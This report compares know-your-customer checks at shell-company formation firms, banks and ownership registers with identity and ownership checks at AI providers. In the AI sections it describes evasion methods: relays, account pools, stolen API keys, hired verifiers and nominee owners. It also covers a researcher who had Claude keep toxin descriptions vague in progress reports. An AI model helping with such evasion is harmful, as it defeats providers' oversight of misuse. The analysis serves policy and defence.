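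Most firms that didn't reply therefore probably had reasons unrelated to risk, but some were put off by it. The share of unanswered emails rose from 45% for the ordinary customer to 58% for the possible terrorist financier, and because the messages were randomly assigned, it is hard to attribute that gap to anything but their content. Percentages based only on replies leave out these silent refusals, which makes the firms look somewhat worse than they were. The Dodgy Shopping Count avoids this problem because it counts every unanswered email as a failure for the customer.

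A firm that offers a company by email might also ask for more documents before completing the sale. The researchers bought no companies in the first experiment, since signing the papers under a false name would have been a crime. In an earlier and much smaller study, Sharman had followed the process with 45 firms to the last step and bought three companies. Allred and colleagues report that none of those firms changed its requirements. This is reasonably good evidence that formation firms apply the requirements they state by email.

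A lax first answer is weaker evidence about a bank than about a formation firm whose work ends when it delivers the company. The bank may still ask for more documents before it opens an account, and it can monitor the customer's transactions afterwards, which a formation firm usually cannot do.

The sample of formation firms probably makes the industry look better than it is. The researchers found most of them through ordinary web searches, and firms that avoid publicity may be more willing to break the rules.

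### The weakest seller

A customer who wants an anonymous company needs only one willing firm. Suppose that each email has an 8.4% chance of success, the rate in the international sample, and that the customer picks firms at random. The chance of at least one anonymous offer after n emails is:

1 − (1 − 0.084)ⁿ

That gives 65% after 12 emails and about 99% after 50. If every firm in the world were as careful as the average firm in a tax haven, where the rate was about 4%, the chance after 50 emails would still be about 87%. The calculation assumes that firms decide independently. A real customer could do better by asking around or by starting in a country with lax firms. Sending 50 emails takes almost no effort, so the difficulty of getting an anonymous company depends on the firms that check nobody, and a large improvement in the average firm does little to keep a persistent customer out.

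The same problem applies to AI, but models are less interchangeable than shell companies. A company from Nevada may serve a launderer as well as one from Jersey, but a weak model cannot always replace a strong one. Someone misusing AI can therefore turn only to the least careful provider whose model is good enough for the job. Few providers have models good enough for the most demanding work, so it is more realistic to expect all of them to apply the same checks than to expect this of thousands of firms.

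Relays take away much of this advantage, because their customers get the same strong models and face only the relay's checks. But an operator who needs thousands of accounts must pass the provider's checks thousands of times, so the provider has more chances to notice the operator than a formation firm has to notice a customer who buys one company.

The weakest seller also matters when users split tasks, because they can send each part of a project to whichever provider allows it. One company's strict rules on a dangerous subject may protect little if another company will answer the same questions.

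### Covert tests of access to AI models

An outsider can measure how often an AI company's identity checks work by applying for access under known conditions. The company's published policy is as poor a guide to its practice as a country's law is to what formation firms do. The number of false accounts the company has found doesn't measure compliance either. Anthropic counted 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used in ten days, but that figure excludes the other applications its checks stopped and any false accounts it missed.

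A brief search found no published audit of whether AI providers or resellers identify their customers. The closest study is *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examined relays under the name "shadow APIs" and appears to be the work on substituted models that Qian cited. It identified 17 such services in 187 academic papers and tested three in depth to see whether buyers received the model they had paid for. It did not examine whether the sellers knew who the buyers were. The study does show that outsiders can test these services and that many of the users are academics.

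The bank experiment could be adapted to test how AI providers check their customers. Auditors could register real companies with different risk profiles, apply for access truthfully, and record whether the provider asks who owns the company and who will use the model. They could also have an employee apply on the owner's behalf, to see whose passport the provider asks for. Random assignment would show whether riskier applicants face closer checks or only more refusals.

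Sharman's team could send a few emails to each of thousands of firms, but there are only a handful of leading AI providers. Auditors would have to send each provider many applications, and a provider that linked the applications might notice the test. Testing cloud platforms, routing services and relays would avoid some of this difficulty, because there are more of them. A provider could also commission a test of its own checks without telling the staff who carry them out. It would know how many test accounts existed, so it could also measure how many its monitoring later found.

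## Company ownership registers in Britain, the United States and the European Union

Each formation firm and bank that Sharman's team wrote to had to find out for itself who owned a company. With an ownership register, the state does part of that work. Companies must report their beneficial owners to a government office, and the police, banks and, in some countries, the public can look them up. Because the entries are in one place, an analyst can also search for the same name across millions of companies, which no single bank could do.

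Companies file their own entries, however, so a dishonest owner can try to file a false one. Britain offers the most evidence on how this works in practice because in 2016 it became the first country to publish its register as open data, which anyone can download and analyse.

### Nine years without identity checks

British law calls a beneficial owner a "person with significant control". According to *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a guide from Companies House, the national company registrar, anyone with more than 25% of a company's shares or votes qualifies. A person who owns none of the company also qualifies if they can appoint or remove its directors or influence its key decisions in some other way.

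For nine years Companies House published these declarations without verifying them. The campaign group Global Witness, which analysed the register as of March 2018, pointed out that company formation firms were legally required to check their customers but Companies House was not, even though it set up about 40% of new companies directly.

Most companies filed something plausible. Global Witness found that 87% named at least one owner, and that the average company had just over one. Some errors were obvious, such as an owner who had not yet been born. Six years later, Jofre and Knobel's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* used data from June 2024 and found a company with 41 listed owners who each claimed between 25% and 50% of the votes, which would add up to more than 1,000%.

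A simple program could reject that entry. Jofre and Knobel warn that such checks can miss a falsehood that several companies repeat consistently, because each record looks correct by itself.

### How owners stay off the register

The easiest method in 2018 was to declare that the company had no person with significant control, which 335,010 companies did. This can be true, for example when four friends own 25% each, so none of them holds more than 25%. But at one business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 registered companies declared the same, and Companies House did not ask for evidence. Honest people also got it wrong. A British cabinet minister and his wife each owned more than 25% of a property company that had declared no such person, and a spokesman blamed an accountant's error.

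Jofre and Knobel found that about 1.1 million of the 6.1 million entities in their data had no ownership record. Some were exempt and others had made mistakes or broken the law, but the data does not show how many were in each group. Many countries require a company without a qualifying owner to name a senior manager instead, but Britain does not.

The Tax Justice Network, where Knobel works, wants to abolish the threshold and have companies declare everyone who holds even one share, as Argentina does. Critics object to the cost. The campaigners reply that companies already have to do most of the work. If Mary owns 40% of a company, its staff must still find out who is behind the other 60%, because one person may hold several small stakes that add up to more than 25%. Jofre and Knobel's data partly supports this reply, since most companies with declared owners have only one or two. A lower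 threshold would still mean more people to verify, and owners could still hide behind nominees. The man who held half a company through five people with 10% each would remain off the register, although those five people would be added to it.

Nominees who lend their names to many companies are fairly easy to spot, but someone who does it only once looks like any other owner. In 2018, 31 people each controlled more than 100 companies, and together they controlled over 9,000. One person in Jofre and Knobel's data had 1,296 entities, the most of anyone. Other investigators had linked this person to a formation agent that sells "shelf companies", which are formed in advance and kept unused until someone buys them, so a long list of companies can have an innocent explanation.

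Chains of companies also make owners harder to find. A British company may name a second British company as its owner if the second one files its own ownership details. This saves corporate groups from filing the same information repeatedly, but anyone looking for the person who owns a company has to follow the chain upwards. Jofre and Knobel found 86,468 entities that listed only other entities as owners. If the company at the top conceals its owner, the owner of every company below it is concealed too. Global Witness counted 46,042 companies that were ultimately controlled by companies declaring no owner. It also found 328 companies in circular structures, where company A names company B as its owner and B names A.

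When a British company is owned through a foreign one, the registrar may be unable to trace the chain of ownership. British rules let a company name a foreign company as its owner only if the foreign company is listed on a recognised stock exchange. Yet 10,150 British companies named a foreign owner registered in a country with no such exchange. Nearly three quarters of these foreign owners had links to a secrecy jurisdiction, a place whose laws help people hide what they own.

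Since 2022, Britain has had a separate register for foreign companies that own British land. According to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), 33,140 had registered by March 2026. A company that fails to register cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against its property, so the authorities can put pressure on it without finding anyone abroad. Fines have been less effective. Companies House had issued 445 penalties worth £23 million for failing to register, but had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them. Trusts remain fairly opaque, because the public can see only the trustee's name. Companies House had approved eight of the 27 applications to see more.

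### A 36% share with full control

Suppose Vera owns 60% of a company called Alpha, and Alpha owns 60% of a company called Beta. If Beta pays out £100,000 in profits, Alpha receives £60,000. If Alpha then pays all of that out to its owners, Vera receives £36,000. Her economic share of Beta is therefore 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

Her voting power is much larger. If each share carries one vote and a simple majority decides, Vera determines how Alpha votes, and Alpha determines what Beta does. The people who own the other 64% of Beta's profits cannot outvote her, except on the few matters where the law or the company's rules require a larger majority.

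Suppose that Beta owns 60% of a third company, Gamma. Vera's economic share falls to 21.6%, below a 25% threshold, but she controls Gamma as firmly as she controls Beta. Someone can also be above the threshold without having control. If Tom owns 30% of a company that owns all of another, he has a 30% economic share of the second company, but other shareholders can outvote him every time.

| Position | Economic share | Above 25%? | Control? |
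|---|---|---|---|
| Vera in Beta | 36% | Yes | Yes |
| Vera in Gamma | 21.6% | No | Yes |
| Tom in the second company | 30% | Yes | No |

Ownership rules need to test both economic shares and control to capture Tom's right to nearly a third of the profits and Vera's control of Gamma. British law treats shares held by a company as belonging to whoever has a majority stake in that company, so it counts Vera as holding 60% of Gamma. The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, multiplies the percentages instead, but it has a separate test for control, so it also covers Vera. Even so, Gamma's entry in the British register would normally name Beta, and a reader would have to look up two more companies to find Vera.

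Tests based on shareholdings are easier to apply than tests of control because someone can check them against a list of shareholders. Control may depend on a private agreement or a family relationship, and Tax Justice Network argues that outsiders often can't assess it without a company's internal documents.

### What Britain checks now

Since 18 November 2025, directors have had to prove their identity before a British company can be formed, and its owners must do so within 14 days. Existing directors and owners had to do the same in stages over the next year. Directors and owners can use the government's online login or an authorised agent, which is a firm under anti-money-laundering supervision. Each person then receives a personal code and attaches it to every company role they hold.

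By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual filing, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). The 12 million appointments in the title are company roles, so someone with five directorships counts five times.

*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites official figures showing that 55% of directors but only 42% of people with significant control had confirmed their identity by the end of June. These figures may be less informative about owners than about directors, because some owners have a separate deadline.

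The law that introduced these checks also let Companies House remove false information. By March 2026 it had removed 151,000 registered office addresses, 119,000 addresses of directors and other officers, and 95,200 addresses of owners from the register. Many companies had used addresses they had no right to use, which sometimes damaged the residents' credit ratings. Removing an address helps those residents, but it does not reveal who owns the company. In the year to March 2026, only 920 companies entered the fast procedure for dissolving companies registered on a false basis.

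Enforcement of the identity checks has begun with small fines. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports the agency's first convictions, in September, in which a court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs. One had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue acting as a director. Nothing in the account suggests that any of them was hiding an owner.

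The checks also did not cover everyone at first. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Companies House announces identity verification implementation date* lists groups that would have to comply only later, including companies that act as directors, the officers of companies named as owners, and people who file documents.

Authorised agents could be another weak point. They had verified 783,000 people by March 2026, about a fifth of the total, and Companies House had suspended 74 agents and removed 56. Its progress report lists complicit agents among the common forms of abuse. The High Court shut down three linked firms described in the report. They had helped to register more than 11,000 companies, mostly for clients in China, without registering with their supervisor or making any anti-money-laundering checks.

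### The United States abandons most of its register

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a similar database at the US Treasury, open to law enforcement but not to the public. Companies began reporting in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, exempted companies formed in the United States.

The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption from ownership reporting was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already reported. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. The Treasury argues that the requirement burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that removing it does not compromise national security.

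The exemption depends on where a company was formed, so a foreigner who owns a company formed in Delaware reports nothing, while one who registers a foreign company there must report. Anyone who wants to stay hidden can therefore form the company in Delaware, and in Sharman's experiments American formation firms were among the least likely to ask for identification.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to overturn the rule, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They argue that FinCEN rewrote a law that only Congress can change. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) puts the share of businesses exempted at 99.9%. The states also want to stop FinCEN from deleting the information companies have already submitted, which it plans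 to finish doing by February 2027. A court could restore the reporting duty after that, but companies would have to submit the information again.

Other states oppose the act itself. In June, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to it, as Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reports. They argue that the power to regulate companies belongs to the states.

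### Privacy and the European court

In 2018 the European Union required its member countries to open their ownership registers to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case from Luxembourg. One of the people who brought the case, a businessman who often travelled to unstable countries, feared that publication would expose him to kidnapping.

The court accepted that fighting money laundering can justify serious intrusions into privacy, but found that opening the registers to everyone went beyond what was strictly necessary. Most people on a register have done nothing wrong, but an entry links a named person to a company and gives the size of their stake, so a stranger can estimate part of that person's wealth and see where they have invested it. Once strangers have copied the information, the person can do little to prevent its misuse.

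The court also held that the press and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the court did not accept this as a reason to give everyone access.

Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days, and others followed. New EU rules from 2024 give access to journalists, researchers and campaigners whose work concerns money laundering, and to people about to do business with a company. Member countries had until July 2026 to put these access rules into national law. From July 2027 the ownership threshold will be "25% or more" instead of "more than 25%", so a company with four equal owners will have to list all of them. The Commission may lower the threshold to 15% for high-risk types of company.

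Supporters of open registers argue that restricted ones get little use. Global Witness noted that searches of British company data rose from about 6 million a year to more than 2 billion after the government stopped charging for them in 2015. Law enforcement had used a closed arrangement for exchanging ownership information with British overseas territories and dependencies only about 70 times in two years. Most of those 2 billion searches had nothing to do with crime, though, so they do not show whether public access is necessary, which was the court's question.

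The stronger argument for publishing the whole register is that outsiders can then analyse all the entries together. Global Witness found the circular structures and the people with hundreds of companies only because it could download every entry. A journalist who may look up only one company at a time cannot do this kind of analysis. Registrars can do it without publishing anything, but in 2018 Companies House had not yet adopted such methods.

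Britain has kept its register public but lets people at serious risk of violence keep their details off it. Since 2025, others can apply to hide home addresses, signatures and exact dates of birth. The businessman from Luxembourg could have kept his details off the register only if he had shown that his own risk was serious.

### Evidence that registers deter or expose crime

From June 2017, Britain required Scottish limited partnerships, a type of firm that money launderers had used in several scandals, to name their owners. By the last quarter of that year, people were forming 80% fewer of them than at the peak, at the end of 2015. Global Witness credits the new rule for the fall. But the peak came 18 months before the rule, and bad publicity may also have put off buyers or made formation agents more cautious. Some customers may have chosen another type of company.

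Identity checks produced a similar reaction. In the two weeks after the checks became compulsory, there were almost twice as many changes of registered owner as a year earlier. From then until the end of March, applications to dissolve companies were up 24%. Some people may have preferred dissolving their companies to revealing themselves. Others were probably closing dormant companies, and a change in Companies House fees in February may have given them another reason to do so.

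The evidence that registers help to expose crime is better, but the numbers are small. In the year to March 2026, Companies House passed 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, which opened 19 investigations. Courts wound up five companies that were still active. One group of companies had filed forged accounts claiming turnovers of up to £642 million. Analysts found shared addresses and directors among them, which are easier to spot in a register than in one company's papers.

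In *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026), Companies House also reports that the tax authority has found more opportunities to identify possible non-compliance, but gives no figures. The National Audit Office's *Reforms to Companies House* describes a study, still in progress in August 2026, of whether the reforms are making the British register more reliable and useful.

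No one has tested registers in a randomised trial, as Sharman's team did with formation firms. A government introduces a register for all its companies at once, often after a scandal and together with other measures, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without it.

### Real names and hidden owners

Under self-declaration, a criminal could enter an invented person or a stranger's stolen identity. An identity check makes both much harder. The criminal now needs a living person who will go through the check and whom the police can find and question.

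The personal code may be just as useful. In 2018, Global Witness could not always tell whether two entries with the same common name and month of birth belonged to one person. Companies House can now connect all the roles to which someone has attached a code. This form of account linking makes it easier to find people who lend their names to hundreds of companies.

The identity check does not establish that the verified person owns the shares or makes the decisions. A nominee with a genuine passport can pass it without lying about who they are. Companies House knows this, and in its business plan for 2026 to 2027 it still promises action against people who hide behind "front directors". The checks also cannot verify an owner whom nobody has declared, as can happen when a company claims that no one owns more than 25% of it.

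MiniMax's alleged relay company could therefore have a verified owner on a public register without revealing its connection to MiniMax, if an employee or a hired nominee held the shares. Registers don't record who gives that person instructions or who receives the company's money or, in this case, its users' conversations, so an investigator would have to find that out another way.

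## Identity checks and ownership rules at AI companies

AI providers have started to ask their customers some of the questions that banks ask. Anthropic has a rule about who may own its business customers, and it asks some users for a passport and a selfie. OpenAI checks people and companies before giving them access to certain models. The companies mostly wrote these requirements themselves, whereas regulators can fine a bank that skips its customer checks.

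### Anthropic's 50% rule

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or Russia, but a Chinese group could once buy access through a subsidiary in another country. The Financial Times had noted a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations from using Claude if their ownership puts them under the control of a country where Anthropic does not sell, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic reasoned that such countries can legally force a company to share data or help their intelligence services, regardless of what its managers abroad would prefer.

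The rule covers control as well as shares, so it should exclude a firm that a Chinese group controls through a chain of companies, even if the group's economic share is below 50%. Two Chinese companies that each own 30% of a firm would apparently exceed the limit together.

According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026), by November 2026 the rules also excluded companies controlled by people from unsupported countries, and employees of companies registered in those countries, even if the employees worked abroad.

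Anthropic did not explain how it would check ownership when it announced the rule. An analyst could look up a customer's shareholders in a company register, then the shareholders of any that are companies themselves, until the chain ended with a person or a headquarters. This is easy if the customer is a subsidiary named in a listed company's annual report. It is harder in Singapore, where the public can look up registered shareholders but not the separate register of the people who control companies. For a Delaware company, there may be no ownership records to look up. In the EU, Anthropic could ask to see ownership records on the grounds that it is about to do business with the company.

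Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the rule would cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic could make that estimate only for customers whose ownership it already knew or suspected, so the rule probably affected many companies that had not been hiding. If some of them turned to relays, Anthropic lost the ability to identify them.

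The rule is much weaker against a company with a hidden owner, such as MiniMax's alleged relay. It gives Anthropic a reason to ban the company once investigators find the owner, but it does not help them do so.

### Which Claude users have to identify themselves

TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that Anthropic began checking the identities of individual users in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need an original official document with their photo, usually a passport, driving licence or identity card. They may also have to take a live selfie to show that they are the person in the document's photo. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or temporary paper documents.

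The person who completes the form to verify an organisation gives their own ID and the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. They do not have to own any of the company.

Anthropic's help page is vague about who must verify their identity. It mentions access to "certain capabilities", routine checks and other safety measures. In June, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), spokesman Michael Aciman said the check applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and who could use it to appeal. In September Anthropic named two triggers: signs of reselling Claude and signs of operating from an unsupported country. Users who fail such a check lose their accounts.

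Anthropic seems mostly to check the identity of users whose accounts have already attracted suspicion, whereas a bank identifies every customer before opening an account. A person who avoids suspicion may therefore never have to show Anthropic a document. Qian mentions that she could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering a check. The operator of the research platform for virologists also got around its ban in May, a month after the checks began.

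Anthropic's selective identity checks spare most users from handing over their documents. The operator of an account pool also faces checks only on the accounts that Anthropic notices, and can abandon those accounts rather than supply a document.

### How OpenAI verifies developers and companies

OpenAI has checked the identity of some API customers since 2025. At first, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, so one person could verify about four organisations a year. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation and may block people who try to verify more, according to its *API Organization Verification*.

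OpenAI also checks the business for some products. The applicant supplies official documents and, if asked, a tax or registration number and proof of authority to act for the company. OpenAI may compare these with official company or tax records, and also asks what the company does or how it plans to use the models. Customers who fail keep their existing access, so a mistake does them less harm than at Anthropic, where a failed check can lead to a ban.

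Neither company asks a business to prepare the names of its owners, although OpenAI may ask for more information. Both could therefore accept the passport of whoever contacts them, as some banks seemed ready to do when Sharman's team wrote to them. That would be a mistake, because an employee of a shell company can have a real passport and real authority to sign for the company without owning it.

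Qian described Claude as the first major consumer AI service to check identity this thoroughly. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* suggested that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI might tighten their requirements in response.

Most of these checks cover the account holder, not the people who use the service through an intermediary. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) binds customers who come through cloud platforms and authorised resellers, and end users of other companies' products built on Claude, though Anthropic may never learn their names.

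Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required intermediary services that give users direct access to its models to get its approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). This is a little like licensing company-formation agents, and several countries that did so had nearly perfect records in Sharman's experiments. A relay has little reason to apply, but OpenAI may now be able to close one for lacking approval, without first working out what the relay's customers were doing.

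### What a genuine passport leaves open

An identity check may be meant to establish that an account holder is a real person, that they are not someone the provider already knows under another account, or that they are the one who will use the answers. A check that establishes one of these facts may reveal nothing about the others. The table shows which evasion methods a provider could expose if it had reliable information of each kind.

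| Method | Holder is a real person | Holder has no other account | Who uses the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in invented names | Exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| One person verifying many accounts | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Hired account holders | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Relay behind a verified account | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Stolen API key | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
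| Company with a nominee owner | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| One person using several providers | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

Passport and selfie checks are best at exposing invented people, but Qian writes that AI tools can produce fake IDs and faces good enough to pass some remote checks. Comparing new documents and faces with earlier ones can also show that one person is behind many accounts. OpenAI's limit depends on some comparison of this kind. Forrester lists easier matching of users among the benefits it expects for Anthropic.

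Hired account holders defeat both measures because each is a real and different person. In November, Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reported that Russian intermediaries were paying migrant workers from Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to verify other people's Claude accounts. The service cost 4,000 to 5,000 roubles (about $50), and the workers received a small part of that. Demand had grown after Anthropic began checking many Russian users in October. Life.ru is a state-funded tabloid that took the story from a Telegram channel, so the details need confirmation. They fit what Qian heard in informal conversations months earlier, that agents were recruiting people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to pass the checks.

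Similar markets exist for other services. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that sells TikTok accounts apparently already verified against China's national ID system. The people who lend their faces can suffer most from this trade. Qian warns that a buyer can reuse a person's face to open a fraudulent bank account or make a deepfake, and that the person may then be held responsible for the fraud.

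Stolen API keys can also defeat identity checks, because the thief uses the account of a customer who may have passed every one. The provider would have to recognise that someone else is now using the account, for example from an unfamiliar network address. Recognising a change of user is also difficult with a relay, because its traffic comes from the same operator every day.

Hiring people still costs money, and the cost grows with the number of accounts. Qian cites a black market where brokers sold iris scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each. At $30 a person, verifying the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used would have cost about $161,000. Moonshot could afford that. But each account carried only about 56 of its requests in ten days, so verification would have added roughly 54 cents to each request. A relay that sells access at a tenth of the official price could hardly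 absorb that if its accounts lasted for so few requests. It could spread the cost by sending more requests through each account, but the accounts would then be easier to notice.

The calculation assumes that the provider checks every account and that prices for Claude would be similar. Anthropic does not check every account, and its descriptions of the large pools do not include the number of accounts that had passed a check. That number would be better evidence about the checks than the size of the pools. At the same price, twelve accounts would cost $360, so identity checks are a much weaker obstacle to a small, carefully planned project than to distillation.

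### Trusted access for security and biology

Providers can require more verification from the few people who want a model's riskiest capabilities than from other users. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Security researchers need such a programme because looking for a flaw to fix can require the same steps as looking for one to exploit. OpenAI first relied on automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

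The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Members of the lower tier, Blue, get fewer refusals from some models. They need the higher tier, Red, to get fewer refusals from OpenAI's Astra model. Approved members can still have requests blocked when these look offensive or ambiguous.

Individual applicants for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October they have also needed a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it, so a thief who steals a member's password can't sign in without the device. Members who remove this protection lose access and must repeat the identity check to regain it.

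The key makes it likely that whoever signs in today is the person OpenAI verified, or at least someone that person gave the key to. It cannot show who the member is working for.

Organisations instead identify themselves and a contact person, describe how they plan to use the programme and agree to legal terms, according to an OpenAI application form. Their software usually connects with an ordinary API key, which a thief can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval, OpenAI therefore accepts requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. Customers with zero data retention must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

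These programmes give a provider stable identities, which make it easier to stop attacks spread across unknown accounts. They also make the provider's mistakes more serious, because a wrongly approved member gets more help than an ordinary user. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some Blue members' access and asked them to reapply.

Anthropic argues that, in biology, providers will have to consider both the account and the institution behind it, and keep enough data to notice misuse. They would also have to decide which institutions and governments to trust, which would often be harder than confirming that an applicant is a biologist. The virologists who reached Claude through relays appeared to be working scientists, some at military institutes, and many could presumably have proved it.

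Checking a scientist's purpose is harder still. In one case Anthropic investigated, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme had Claude keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. An application for trusted access could be just as vague. Applicants may also be sincerely mistaken about the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Some learned the real purpose only after a promotion.

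### Identity checks at cloud companies

Some proposals would place the duty to verify customers on companies that rent out computing power instead of on AI providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023, starts from the premise that training a very large model takes a great deal of computing power, which only certain companies can supply. These companies would verify customers who used more than a set amount, keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that the scheme covered the most advanced models without burdening everyone else.

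The proposal was also meant to close a gap in export controls. A foreign company that could not buy advanced chips might still rent them from a cloud company. The cloud company can end a rental at any time, whereas a sold chip is hard to take back.

The US government had already started on a related rule. A January 2021 presidential order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed detailed requirements, which covered beneficial owners and customers who came through foreign resellers. Under a 2023 order, the companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not yet issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the 2021 order remained in place.

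A threshold designed to find people training frontier models would miss most of the misuse that AI providers have described. Sending a few dozen questions to Claude does not require a cloud account. Running a downloaded model on rented chips does, but it needs far less computing power than training one. To catch misuse of this kind, cloud companies would have to check many more ordinary customers. They would also have to inspect customers' work to see what they were asking the model, which would be far more intrusive than checking their identities.

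### Who holds the passport photos

Thieves want passport numbers and face scans, and a person can't replace their face after a leak. Persona, the company that carries out Anthropic's identity checks, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them on Persona's system, for instance during an appeal, but does not copy them to its own. Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them and promises not to train its models on them.

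This arrangement protects the images if someone breaks into Anthropic, but Persona collects such images for many companies, which makes it a more valuable target. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic's help page gave no specific retention period and that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about concentrating identity data with vendors. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents after an attack on a contractor. Discord had requested the photos to handle appeals about users' ages, and Anthropic may also use IDs in appeals.

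More companies also seem to have gained access to users' verification data. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic promised that this data would stay between the user, Persona and Anthropic. By August, the page referred to "fraud prevention partners" instead of Persona alone.

Deleting the images soon after each check would reduce the damage from a breach. But to recognise someone who returns under another account, a provider has to keep something for comparison, such as a document number or a mathematical description of the face. Stronger protection against account pools therefore conflicts to some extent with keeping less data.

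Identity checks also reduce users' anonymity, which matters because people ask AI models about illnesses, debts and legal trouble. Once a provider has verified users' names, a court can order it to reveal who asked. Anthropic commits not to share identity data, except in response to valid legal demands. Defenders of the checks usually reply that only a few users face one, and Forrester agrees that simple questions don't need one. This argument is strongest for trusted access, where people choose to identify themselves in return for a benefit, and weaker for flagged users, who may lose their accounts if they refuse.

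### People with the wrong passport

In October 2026, Russian citizens living abroad reported that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded their passports. One was living in New Zealand on a four-year visa and had paid for his subscription two days earlier, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. At least one appealed without success.

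Anthropic's rules do not exclude any nationality, as Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) also points out, and the company had not commented on the complaints. Some Chinese citizens reported losing their accounts and others reported passing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The passports may not have caused the bans, because Anthropic tends to check accounts that already look suspicious, and one user published a message in which the company cited many other signals. Still, a ban within moments of the upload suggests that the document mattered.

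Anthropic's regional rules depend on where people are, which company employs them and who controls that company. A passport does not establish any of these. It shows citizenship, which is at best a clue to where someone lives, and does not show whether a British citizen works for a company in Moscow. If Anthropic treats citizenship as evidence of location, it will exclude emigrants, some of whom left because they oppose the government the rule is aimed at.

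Other people have no acceptable document. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 800 million people lack official proof of identity. OpenAI accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards, which may help some migrants. Neither company accepts digital IDs, even those issued by governments.

Forrester expects some people who cannot or will not pass a check to switch to providers without checks or to run models on their own computers. This weakens the protection only if those alternatives are good enough for harmful work (the weakest-seller problem). Qian argues that every new barrier, from phone verification to selfies, has created a business in getting around it. Honest users who leave and buy access from a relay also help to hide its other customers. Providers could limit this effect by reserving strict checks for dangerous capabilities, because most people would then have no reason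 to leave.

### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

Cryptographers have developed personhood credentials, also called proof of personhood, which let people show a website that they are real and have not already registered there, without revealing who they are.

An issuer, such as a government office, first verifies someone and makes sure it has not given them a credential before. It then certifies a secret number, s, that stays on the person's phone. When the person opens an account, the phone sends the provider a mathematical proof that it holds a certified secret, without disclosing which one. This is called a zero-knowledge proof. The phone also calculates a code:

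code = f(s, provider's name)

The function f is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can work out s from the code. A person always gets the same code at a given provider, so the provider can refuse them a second account. Their code at another provider is different, and the two companies cannot tell that both codes belong to the same person.

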